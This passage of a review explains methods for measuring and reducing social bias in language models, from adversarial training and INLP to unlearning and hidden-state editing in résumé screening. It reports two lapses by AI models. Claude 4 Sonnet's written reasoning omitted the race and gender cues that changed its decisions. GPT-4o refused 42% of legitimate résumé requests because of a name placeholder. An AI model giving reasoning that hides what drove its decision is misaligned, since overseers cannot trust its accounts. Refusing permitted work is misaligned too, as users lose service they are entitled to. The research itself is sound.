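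In adversarial training, a second network (the adversary) tries to predict the dialect from the main network's hidden state. The main network learns to classify sentiment while making the adversary fail:

main network's loss = sentiment loss − λ × adversary's loss

The constant λ sets the weight on defeating the adversary in the main network's training objective. Han and colleagues froze the tweet encoder, DeepMoji, and trained two layers on top of it.

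They then measured leakage, the accuracy with which a new linear classifier could recover the dialect from either the hidden state or the system's sentiment score. Chance accuracy is 50%. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of sad tweets that the system classifies as sad. All figures are percentages or percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Accuracy | TPR gap | TNR gap | Leakage, hidden state | Leakage, output |
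|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 71.6 | 31.8 | 48.4 | 85.6 | 70.1 |
| INLP | 68.5 | 25.1 | 40.7 | 66.6 | 66.2 |
| One adversary | 74.3 | 13.0 | 28.6 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| Three diverse adversaries | 74.5 | 8.4 | 24.7 | 84.5 | 61.1 |

INLP hid the dialect far better than a single adversary did, yet it left a TPR gap almost twice as large. The last column shows why. The final layer combines the hundreds of numbers in a hidden state into one score, and only that score affects the decision. With adversarial training, most of the dialect information lies in directions that the final layer ignores. After INLP, a linear classifier predicts the dialect hardly better from the hidden state than from the output, so nearly all the dialect information it can still find is also in the sentiment score.

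Simple arithmetic links the output to the gaps. Suppose the system labels tweets in one dialect happy more often, whatever their true sentiment. On balanced test data, someone who guesses the dialect from the predicted label will be right with probability

50% + (TPR gap + TNR gap) / 4

This gives 70.1% for the untreated model, 66.5% for INLP and 60.4% for one adversary, close to the measured leakage of 70.1%, 66.2% and 61.5%. Leakage from the output therefore measures nearly the same thing as the gaps, while leakage from the hidden state sets no lower limit on their size.

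Adversarial training also improved accuracy. Relying on dialect helps a model on the skewed training data but hurts it on a balanced test, so a model that stops relying on dialect makes fewer mistakes there.

The comparison favours the adversary in some ways, because it could reshape the two trainable layers, whereas INLP could only delete directions from fixed vectors. Han and colleagues also considered the gap on separate development data when they chose λ. In the original INLP experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues reached a gap of 15 points at the same skew, with an accuracy of 67%, so INLP does not always leave a gap of 25.1 points. The mismatch between leakage and fairness remains whichever method performs better, because the adversary removed almost no recoverable information from the hidden state and still cut the TPR gap by more than half.

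### Smaller gaps through worse service

A TPR gap can also shrink because the better-served group's TPR falls more than the other group's. Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023), in *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*, argue that debiasing should narrow the gap substantially without lowering performance for the group that did worse before. They tested this on 28 professions from *Bias in Bios*, using logistic regression to predict the profession. The figures are percentages averaged over five runs, and the gap is the root mean square over professions.

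| Measure | Untreated | CDA | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.89 | 79.79 | 78.14 |
| TPR gap | 15.65 | 14.15 | 12.11 |
| TPR for women | 80.58 | 80.56 | 78.90 |
| TPR for men | 78.70 | 78.51 | 76.77 |

INLP narrowed the gap by more than a fifth, but the classifier then failed to recognise the professions of about 17 more of every 1,000 women and 19 more of every 1,000 men. Women's true positive rate fell in about half of the professions. If an employer uses the system to decide who sees a job advertisement, a female surgeon who no longer sees it does not benefit from more male surgeons missing it too.

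Zhu and colleagues conclude that debiasing comes at a cost to every group. That is fair for INLP, but CDA lowered women's rate by only 0.02 points. Their other evidence needs a baseline as well. CDA widened the gap in 39% of professions, which sounds bad, but a method that did nothing would widen about half of the gaps through random variation between training runs. By that standard INLP did well, since it widened the gap in only 14% of professions. (The paper's discussion says more than a third, which conflicts with its own table.)

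A method that directly aims for equal true positive rates reduced the gap to 11.98, slightly below INLP's, but it lowered accuracy by 7.08 points, about four times as much as INLP did. None of the four methods that Zhu and colleagues tested met both of their conditions in more than half of the cases.

### Intervening during further training

If fine-tuning brings bias back, one answer is to change how the model trains at that stage. Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *Robust Debias*, replace the usual training objective, which minimises the average loss over all examples, with one that concentrates on the groups where the model does worst:

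minimise, over the weights, the largest average loss of any group

RobustDebias uses an extra network to find groups of similar sentences, gives more weight to rare types of bias, and trains on the largest losses within the groups. It needs no list of word pairs. Suppose that 90% of the sentences have a loss of 1 and the other 10% have a loss of 3. Ordinary training minimizes the average, 1.2, which it can lower most by improving on the large group. The RobustDebias objective uses only the loss of 3.

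Gandhi and colleagues trained BERT on 157,076 template sentences about gender, race and religion. Compared with the ordinary objective, RobustDebias lowered the StereoSet stereotype score from 59.15 to 52.25 and raised the language modelling score from 83.78 to 85.35. It also lowered the CrowS-Pairs gender score from 57.65 to 52.25.

These results don't show whether a finished system becomes fairer. Gandhi and colleagues describe the training as fine-tuning, but the model learned to fill in masked group words, which is closer to continued pretraining on specialised text. They evaluated the model only on StereoSet, SEAT and CrowS-Pairs.

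One experiment with RobustDebias gives limited evidence about whether debiasing lasts. After the first round of training, the model was trained again on sentences about body type, age and ability, and its stereotype score rose from 52.25 to 56.51. This was still well below the 64.15 of the model trained with the ordinary objective, but much of the improvement was lost, even though the new sentences were not chosen for stereotypes about gender, race or religion.

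### Unlearning stereotypes in larger models

Arzaghi and colleagues did test finished systems, with three larger models: Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters), Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion) and Gemma-2 (2 billion). They first trained each one on questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. The training loss has four parts:

−λ₁ L_unlearn + λ₂ L_learn + λ₃ (p_stereo − p_anti)² + λ₄ L_norm

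The first part makes the stereotypical answer less likely, and the second makes the anti-stereotypical answer more likely. The third prevents overcorrection by penalising any difference between the two answers' probabilities. An older unlearning method without this third part left Gemma choosing the anti-stereotypical answer with a probability of almost 1. The last part keeps the model close to its original behaviour on neutral questions.

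The researchers then used the models to predict, from tables of personal data, whether someone is employed, whether they earn more than $50,000 a year, and whether they are a good credit risk. They turned each record into text, including the person's sex, and fine-tuned a small set of added weights. They did no further debiasing at this stage.

The table gives results for the income task. The answer gap is the difference between the probabilities of the two answers in the unlearning test. Demographic parity compares how often the model predicts "yes" for men and women, and equalised odds compares its error rates for the two groups. All three measures are 0 when the model treats the groups alike.

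| Model | Answer gap | Demographic parity | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.308 → 0.303 | 0.300 → 0.280 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.313 → 0.303 | 0.315 → 0.280 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.418 → 0.029 | 0.342 → 0.331 | 0.399 → 0.362 |

Only a small part of the benefit carried over to the downstream task. Unlearning cut the answer gap by 85% to 93%, but it improved equalised odds by 7% to 11% and demographic parity by only 2% to 3%. The income records help explain why. If a larger share of the men than of the women in the data earn over $50,000, a model that learns to reproduce the labels will predict "yes" for men more often, whatever its bias before fine-tuning.

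Across the three models, three tasks and three fairness measures, 23 of 27 comparisons improved. Demographic parity and equalised odds each improved in eight of nine comparisons, with p-values of 0.019. Accuracy parity, the difference in accuracy between men and women, improved in seven, with a p-value of 0.089, so Arzaghi and colleagues overstate the result by calling the improvement significant on all three measures. These p-values match a one-sided sign test, which counts improvements regardless of size and assumes the nine comparisons are independent, although they share models and datasets. Three of the four comparisons that did not improve came from the credit data, the smallest of the three datasets, where Llama's equalised odds figure worsened from 0.130 to 0.240.

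Unlearning worked better when combined with changes to the task data. In one version of the employment task, the researchers kept Llama frozen and trained a logistic regression classifier on its vectors. The demographic parity difference was 0.084 before debiasing, 0.071 with unlearning alone, 0.080 with CDA on the task data alone, and 0.014 with both. Gemma and Phi showed the same pattern. *How Far Can It Go?* also recommends combining the two kinds of intervention, although it found a much smaller extra benefit.

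### Why the findings conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure task-level bias. One type of test inserts a gender word into otherwise identical text and records how the output changes. CDA did well on such a test in STS-B, and SentDebias did well on one in biographies. Both methods target gender words, so they should help most here. The TPR gap compares results on texts by or about real men and women, which differ in many other ways. A method can therefore do well on a word-insertion test and leave the TPR gap unchanged, as SentDebias did on the same biographies.

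Whether an intrinsic test tracks task-level bias can also depend on the text used for the test. An earlier study found that the ease of extracting gender from a model's vectors, measured by a compression rate, correlated closely with task-level bias. *Choose Your Lenses* points out that the study made both measurements on the same dataset, and reports that the correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the compression rate was measured on a different one. The original correlation may therefore have reflected how the model represented that dataset's texts rather than the model's general level of bias.

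The amount of task data probably matters as well. As a rough illustration, suppose that pretraining counts as much as 10,000 task examples, so that after n examples the model's gender association is

(10,000 × pretrained association + n × association in the task data) / (10,000 + n)

In a hypothetical example, the task data has an association of 0.3, the original model 0.5 and the debiased model 0.1. After fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, the original model is at 0.43 and the debiased model at 0.17, so debiasing still makes a large difference. After 250,000 examples, they are at 0.31 and 0.29, and the difference is small.

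This fits the results of Webster and colleagues. Their debiased models kept their advantage on STS-B, which has a few thousand training pairs, but not on *Bias in Bios*, which has hundreds of thousands of biographies. The two tasks also differ in their tests and in how well they match the CDA word list, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the amount of training data. Fine-tuning the same two models on increasingly large samples of one dataset would isolate that effect.

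A developer can also prompt a model without fine-tuning it. The model's weights then stay as they were after pretraining, and no labelled examples override its associations. Arzaghi and colleagues cite studies of prompted models and of text summarisation that found stronger links between intrinsic and task-level bias than studies of fine-tuned models did.

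## Hiring and other decisions made by larger models

Most users of larger language models describe the task in a prompt, sometimes with a few worked examples, instead of fine-tuning the model. Researchers call this in-context learning.

### Whether bias carries over to prompted answers

*The Gaps between Pre-train and Downstream Settings in Bias Evaluation and Debiasing* (2024) compared in-context learning with fine-tuning. The study measured gender bias in eight small models with three intrinsic tests, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, and three task-level tests. For all nine pairings of an intrinsic test with a task-level test, the correlation between the two scores across models was higher with in-context learning (0.29 to 0.44) than after fine-tuning (−0.02 to 0.25). But with only eight models, a correlation must reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant, so none of these correlations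 is convincing on its own.

The study also compared CDA with an instruction to avoid stereotypes, after adjusting CDA to reduce bias by the same amount. CDA lowered task performance more and changed the models' final hidden states more. Their average cosine similarity to the original states was 0.58 to 0.66 with CDA, compared with 0.81 to 0.87 with the instruction.

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, found a much stronger link between bias before and after prompting. They measured bias the same way at both stages, with a coreference task in which the model chooses which of two occupations a pronoun refers to. An occupation's selection bias is the difference between how often the model chooses it for male pronouns and for female pronouns. If a model chooses the mechanic in 80% of sentences with "he" and 50% of those with "she", the bias is 30 points.

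Sivakumar and colleagues calculated this figure for 40 occupations, first from the model's plain word predictions and then from its answers to a multiple-choice prompt. In four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the two sets of figures correlated at 0.94 or higher. In a question-answering test, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age but was as low as 0.42 for nationality.

These correlations compare occupations within one model, while those in the fine-tuning study compare models, so 0.94 and 0.44 measure different things. The correlation can also stay high when prompting reduces the amount of bias. In Llama 3 70B, a plain prompt cut the average selection bias from 22.0 to 9.9 points, but the correlation was 0.94, so the model kept the same pattern of stereotypes in a weaker form.

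The researchers then tried several remedies that change only the prompt. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B.

| Prompt | Average selection bias (points) | Correlation with bias before prompting |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 27.8 | 0.98 |
| Debiasing instruction | 25.8 | 0.96 |
| Model first explains possible stereotypes | 29.0 | 0.97 |
| Neutral placeholders first, then the original words | 5.7 | 0.69 |
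| Statements that reverse stereotypes about "all" workers | 18.1 | −0.62 |
| Statements that reverse stereotypes about "most" workers | 9.3 | −0.47 |

The reversing statements, such as "all flutists are men", came before the question. The negative correlations mean that some of the bias had changed direction, with the model now tending to choose against the stereotypes. Irrelevant statements such as "all people are alive" left the bias at about 28.9 points, which shows that the content of the reversing statements mattered.

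No remedy worked in every model. Placeholders left correlations of 0.88 to 0.95 in the other three models, and the statements about "all" workers left a correlation of 0.87 in Falcon 40B.

### Hiring prompts with realistic details

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tests whether anti-bias instructions still work in hiring. Karvonen and Marks took real résumés of information technology workers and changed only the name and pronouns, to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate. The model then decided whether to interview the person. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between groups with otherwise identical résumés.

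Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement of fair hiring principles. The simple prompts added little else. The realistic ones also named a company (Meta, General Motors or Palantir) and included text from its careers page about its culture. Some also had an instruction to accept only about the top 10% of candidates.

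With simple prompts, the instructions appeared to work. With Meta's details added, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o interviewed Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White ones. Asking for brief reasoning before the answer mostly removed this gap, but it returned when the prompt also required high selectivity. The largest gaps in the study were about 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and up to 15 points for single instructions. Every gap produced by the added details favoured Black and female candidates. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

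Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned either. In one case, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" because her government IT experience was transferable, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mostly in government and the military.

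An audit with plain prompts could miss gaps of this size. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of identical applications with a short prompt and no company culture text. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 points. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by 3.0 points at most.

### Affine concept editing

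Karvonen and Marks also edited the hidden states of open models with affine concept editing. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) developed this technique in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* because ordinary projection treats 0 as the neutral value of a concept. Hidden states are often far from 0, so setting a component to 0 can produce a vector unlike any the later layers normally receive.

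The method sets the component to a chosen reference value b instead. If u is the direction, with length 1, and v the hidden state, the edited vector is

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

In the earlier projection example, the vector (3, 1) had a component of 2.6 along (0.6, 0.8). Ordinary projection set that component to 0, which gave (1.44, −1.08). Suppose the average component is 2 for one group and 4 for the other, so the midpoint is 3. The affine edit then sets the component to 3 instead of 0, which gives (3.24, 1.32).

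For hiring, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on synthetic decision prompts about people of different races and genders. At each layer, average the hidden states for each group over all tokens.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's, divide each number by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives one direction for race and one for gender.
3. Set b for each direction to the midpoint between the two groups' average components.
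4. While the model reads a résumé, move the race and gender components of every token's hidden state towards these midpoints, at every layer.

SentDebias and INLP set the removed components to 0 and usually act on one vector per text or on the final hidden states. The affine method acts at every layer, where it needs only one direction per attribute.

The reference value matters because the rest of the model stays fixed. Ordinary projection and the affine edit give vectors that differ only by the constant bu. A newly trained linear classifier could adjust for that constant, but the later layers of a prompted model can't. In early tests, setting the components to 0 worked for Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

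A linear probe may still detect race or gender after this procedure. Dividing by the standard deviations in step 2 turns the direction away from the difference between the group averages, so removing that direction usually leaves some of the difference. For example, if the averages differ by (1, 1) and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, a difference of (−0.2, 0.4) remains. Karvonen and Marks aimed to change decisions rather than erase every trace of race and gender.

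### What the edit achieved and what it cost

The table shows the race gap in interview rates, averaged over the four anti-bias instructions. A positive number means the rate was higher for Black candidates. The last column shows the effect of the edit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Simple prompt | Meta details | Meta details, edited model | Change in MMLU accuracy |
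|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

After editing, the average gaps were typically under 1 point and below 2.5 in every test. The largest remaining gap was for gender in Mistral, where editing reduced the advantage for women from 6.8 points to 2.4.

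The averages understate how much the results varied, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. With Meta's details, the edited Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 points under another. The edited Mistral's four race gaps averaged 0.6 points, or 1.9 points if their direction is ignored. Some of this variation is noise, since each instruction was tested on only about 110 different résumés.

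The edit also worked on a cue that wasn't used to build it. Karvonen and Marks replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network, using Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, to signal a Black candidate and Georgetown and Emory to signal a White one. Gemma-3 12B favoured the Howard and Morehouse candidates by 7.6 points before the edit and the Georgetown and Emory candidates by 2.1 points after it. This is better evidence than a test with the same kind of names, though the colleges may also differ in perceived prestige.

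General performance suffered little except in Gemma-3 12B, but the edit also changed how many people some models accepted. With Meta's details, Gemma-3 12B's overall interview rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks say that such changes mainly reflect correcting bias. But that can't explain most of Gemma's increase, because raising White candidates' rate to that of Black candidates would have added only about 5 points, and the edited model accepted more people from both groups. Mistral's rate fell from 39.7% to 32.9%.

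### Smaller gaps for the wrong reason

A side effect of this kind can also produce a better bias score. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, studied BBQ, a set of questions about people from different groups. Some of its questions don't give enough information, so the right answer is "unknown". For these questions, the bias score is

share answered with a group × (2 × share of those answers that fit the stereotype − 1)

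If a model names a group in 80% of cases and 70% of those answers fit the stereotype, the score is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. If the model names a group half as often, the score falls to 0.16, even if 70% of those answers still fit the stereotype.

Li and colleagues edited the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B along a direction that separated stereotypical from non-stereotypical answers. The bias score on ambiguous questions fell in all 11 categories. On questions with a clear answer, a different score, which counts only answers that name a group, fell in eight categories but rose for age and religion. In a test on six categories, the edited model also wrongly switched to "unknown" on 20.8% of the questions with a clear answer. Llama-3.2-3B, by contrast, answered about as often as before, and its preference score fell in all six categories tested.

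The Qwen experiment used a much harsher edit than the hiring test. It subtracted eight times the component along the direction, which reversed the component and made it seven times as large. The hiring test also allowed only "yes" or "no", so refusals can't explain its smaller gaps between groups. But the Qwen results show why a study of projection should report how often a model answers or accepts, as well as those gaps.

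A model can also treat groups equally while its internal states contain information that could change its decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in a name associated with Black or White people. The model treated the two groups alike, yet the difference between their average hidden states grew through most of its layers. Adding a multiple of that difference at sensitive layers reversed nearly all decisions in some tests. The multiples were as large as 40, so the experiment shows that the information can change decisions, but not that it does so in normal use. However, another language model found prompts that led Gemma to disadvantage Black applicants even though they did not ask it to. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that in hiring, too, an internal signal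 that influenced decisions differed between groups although hiring rates did not.

### Biases that survive rewording

The hiring results depended heavily on the prompt, which raises the question of how to tell a stable bias from one that a particular wording produces. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, propose a measure, although they study repetitive choices and not social bias. They ask a model 30 times to choose a random item, such as a butterfly, and then ask for the same choice in 30 everyday situations, such as decorating an invitation. Their score is

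share of direct answers that give the top answer × share of reworded answers that give the same one

One model chose the monarch butterfly in 100% of direct answers and 93% of reworded ones, for a score of 0.93. It chose the number 42 in 73% of direct answers and 13% of reworded ones, for a score of 0.10. Vo and colleagues call the first bias deep and the second shallow. In both kinds of bias, the top answer must make up more than 65% of direct answers, and a deep bias must also score above 0.40.

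They tried to reduce both kinds in Olmo-3-7B-SFT, an open model, by optimising its instructions or by training it to give varied answers.

| Share of 4,442 questions | Before | New instructions | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep bias | 10.8% | 9.2% | 6.3% |
| Shallow bias | 25.0% | 19.2% | 14.7% |

The instructions removed 15% of deep biases and 23% of shallow ones, while training removed 42% and 41%. Vo and colleagues conclude that deep biases are harder to remove because their share fell by fewer percentage points with both methods, but deep biases were also less common to begin with. Proportionally, only the instructions were less effective against deep biases, which fits the case for changing a model's weights or hidden states when a bias persists across prompts. It is unknown whether the same holds for stereotypes or for projection.

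### Where editing remains untested

The hiring experiments show that a linear edit can make a model's decisions much more equal without retraining. Karvonen and Marks didn't test INLP or SentDebias on this task, so the experiments don't show that either method would do the same.

They also covered only two racial groups and two genders. A single direction with one midpoint can't generally equalise three religions, and correcting one attribute may affect another. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) found that some interventions aimed at education reduced gender bias but increased racial bias.

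Every hiring decision in the study was a "yes" or a "no". A model might accept men and women equally often but still describe them differently in a reference letter, which interview rates would not show. Measuring that would require comparing the letters and checking whether edits at every layer make long texts less accurate or coherent.

Users of closed models can't edit hidden states, although the companies that run the models could. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested two alternatives on Japanese résumés with five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Candidates with female names scored an average of 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to ignore names and gender made no meaningful difference, while removing the names eliminated nearly all of the gap. But GPT-4o then refused 42% of the requests, apparently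 because the placeholder for the name triggered its safety filter. Removing names also leaves other clues, such as the colleges that affected decisions in Karvonen and Marks's experiments.
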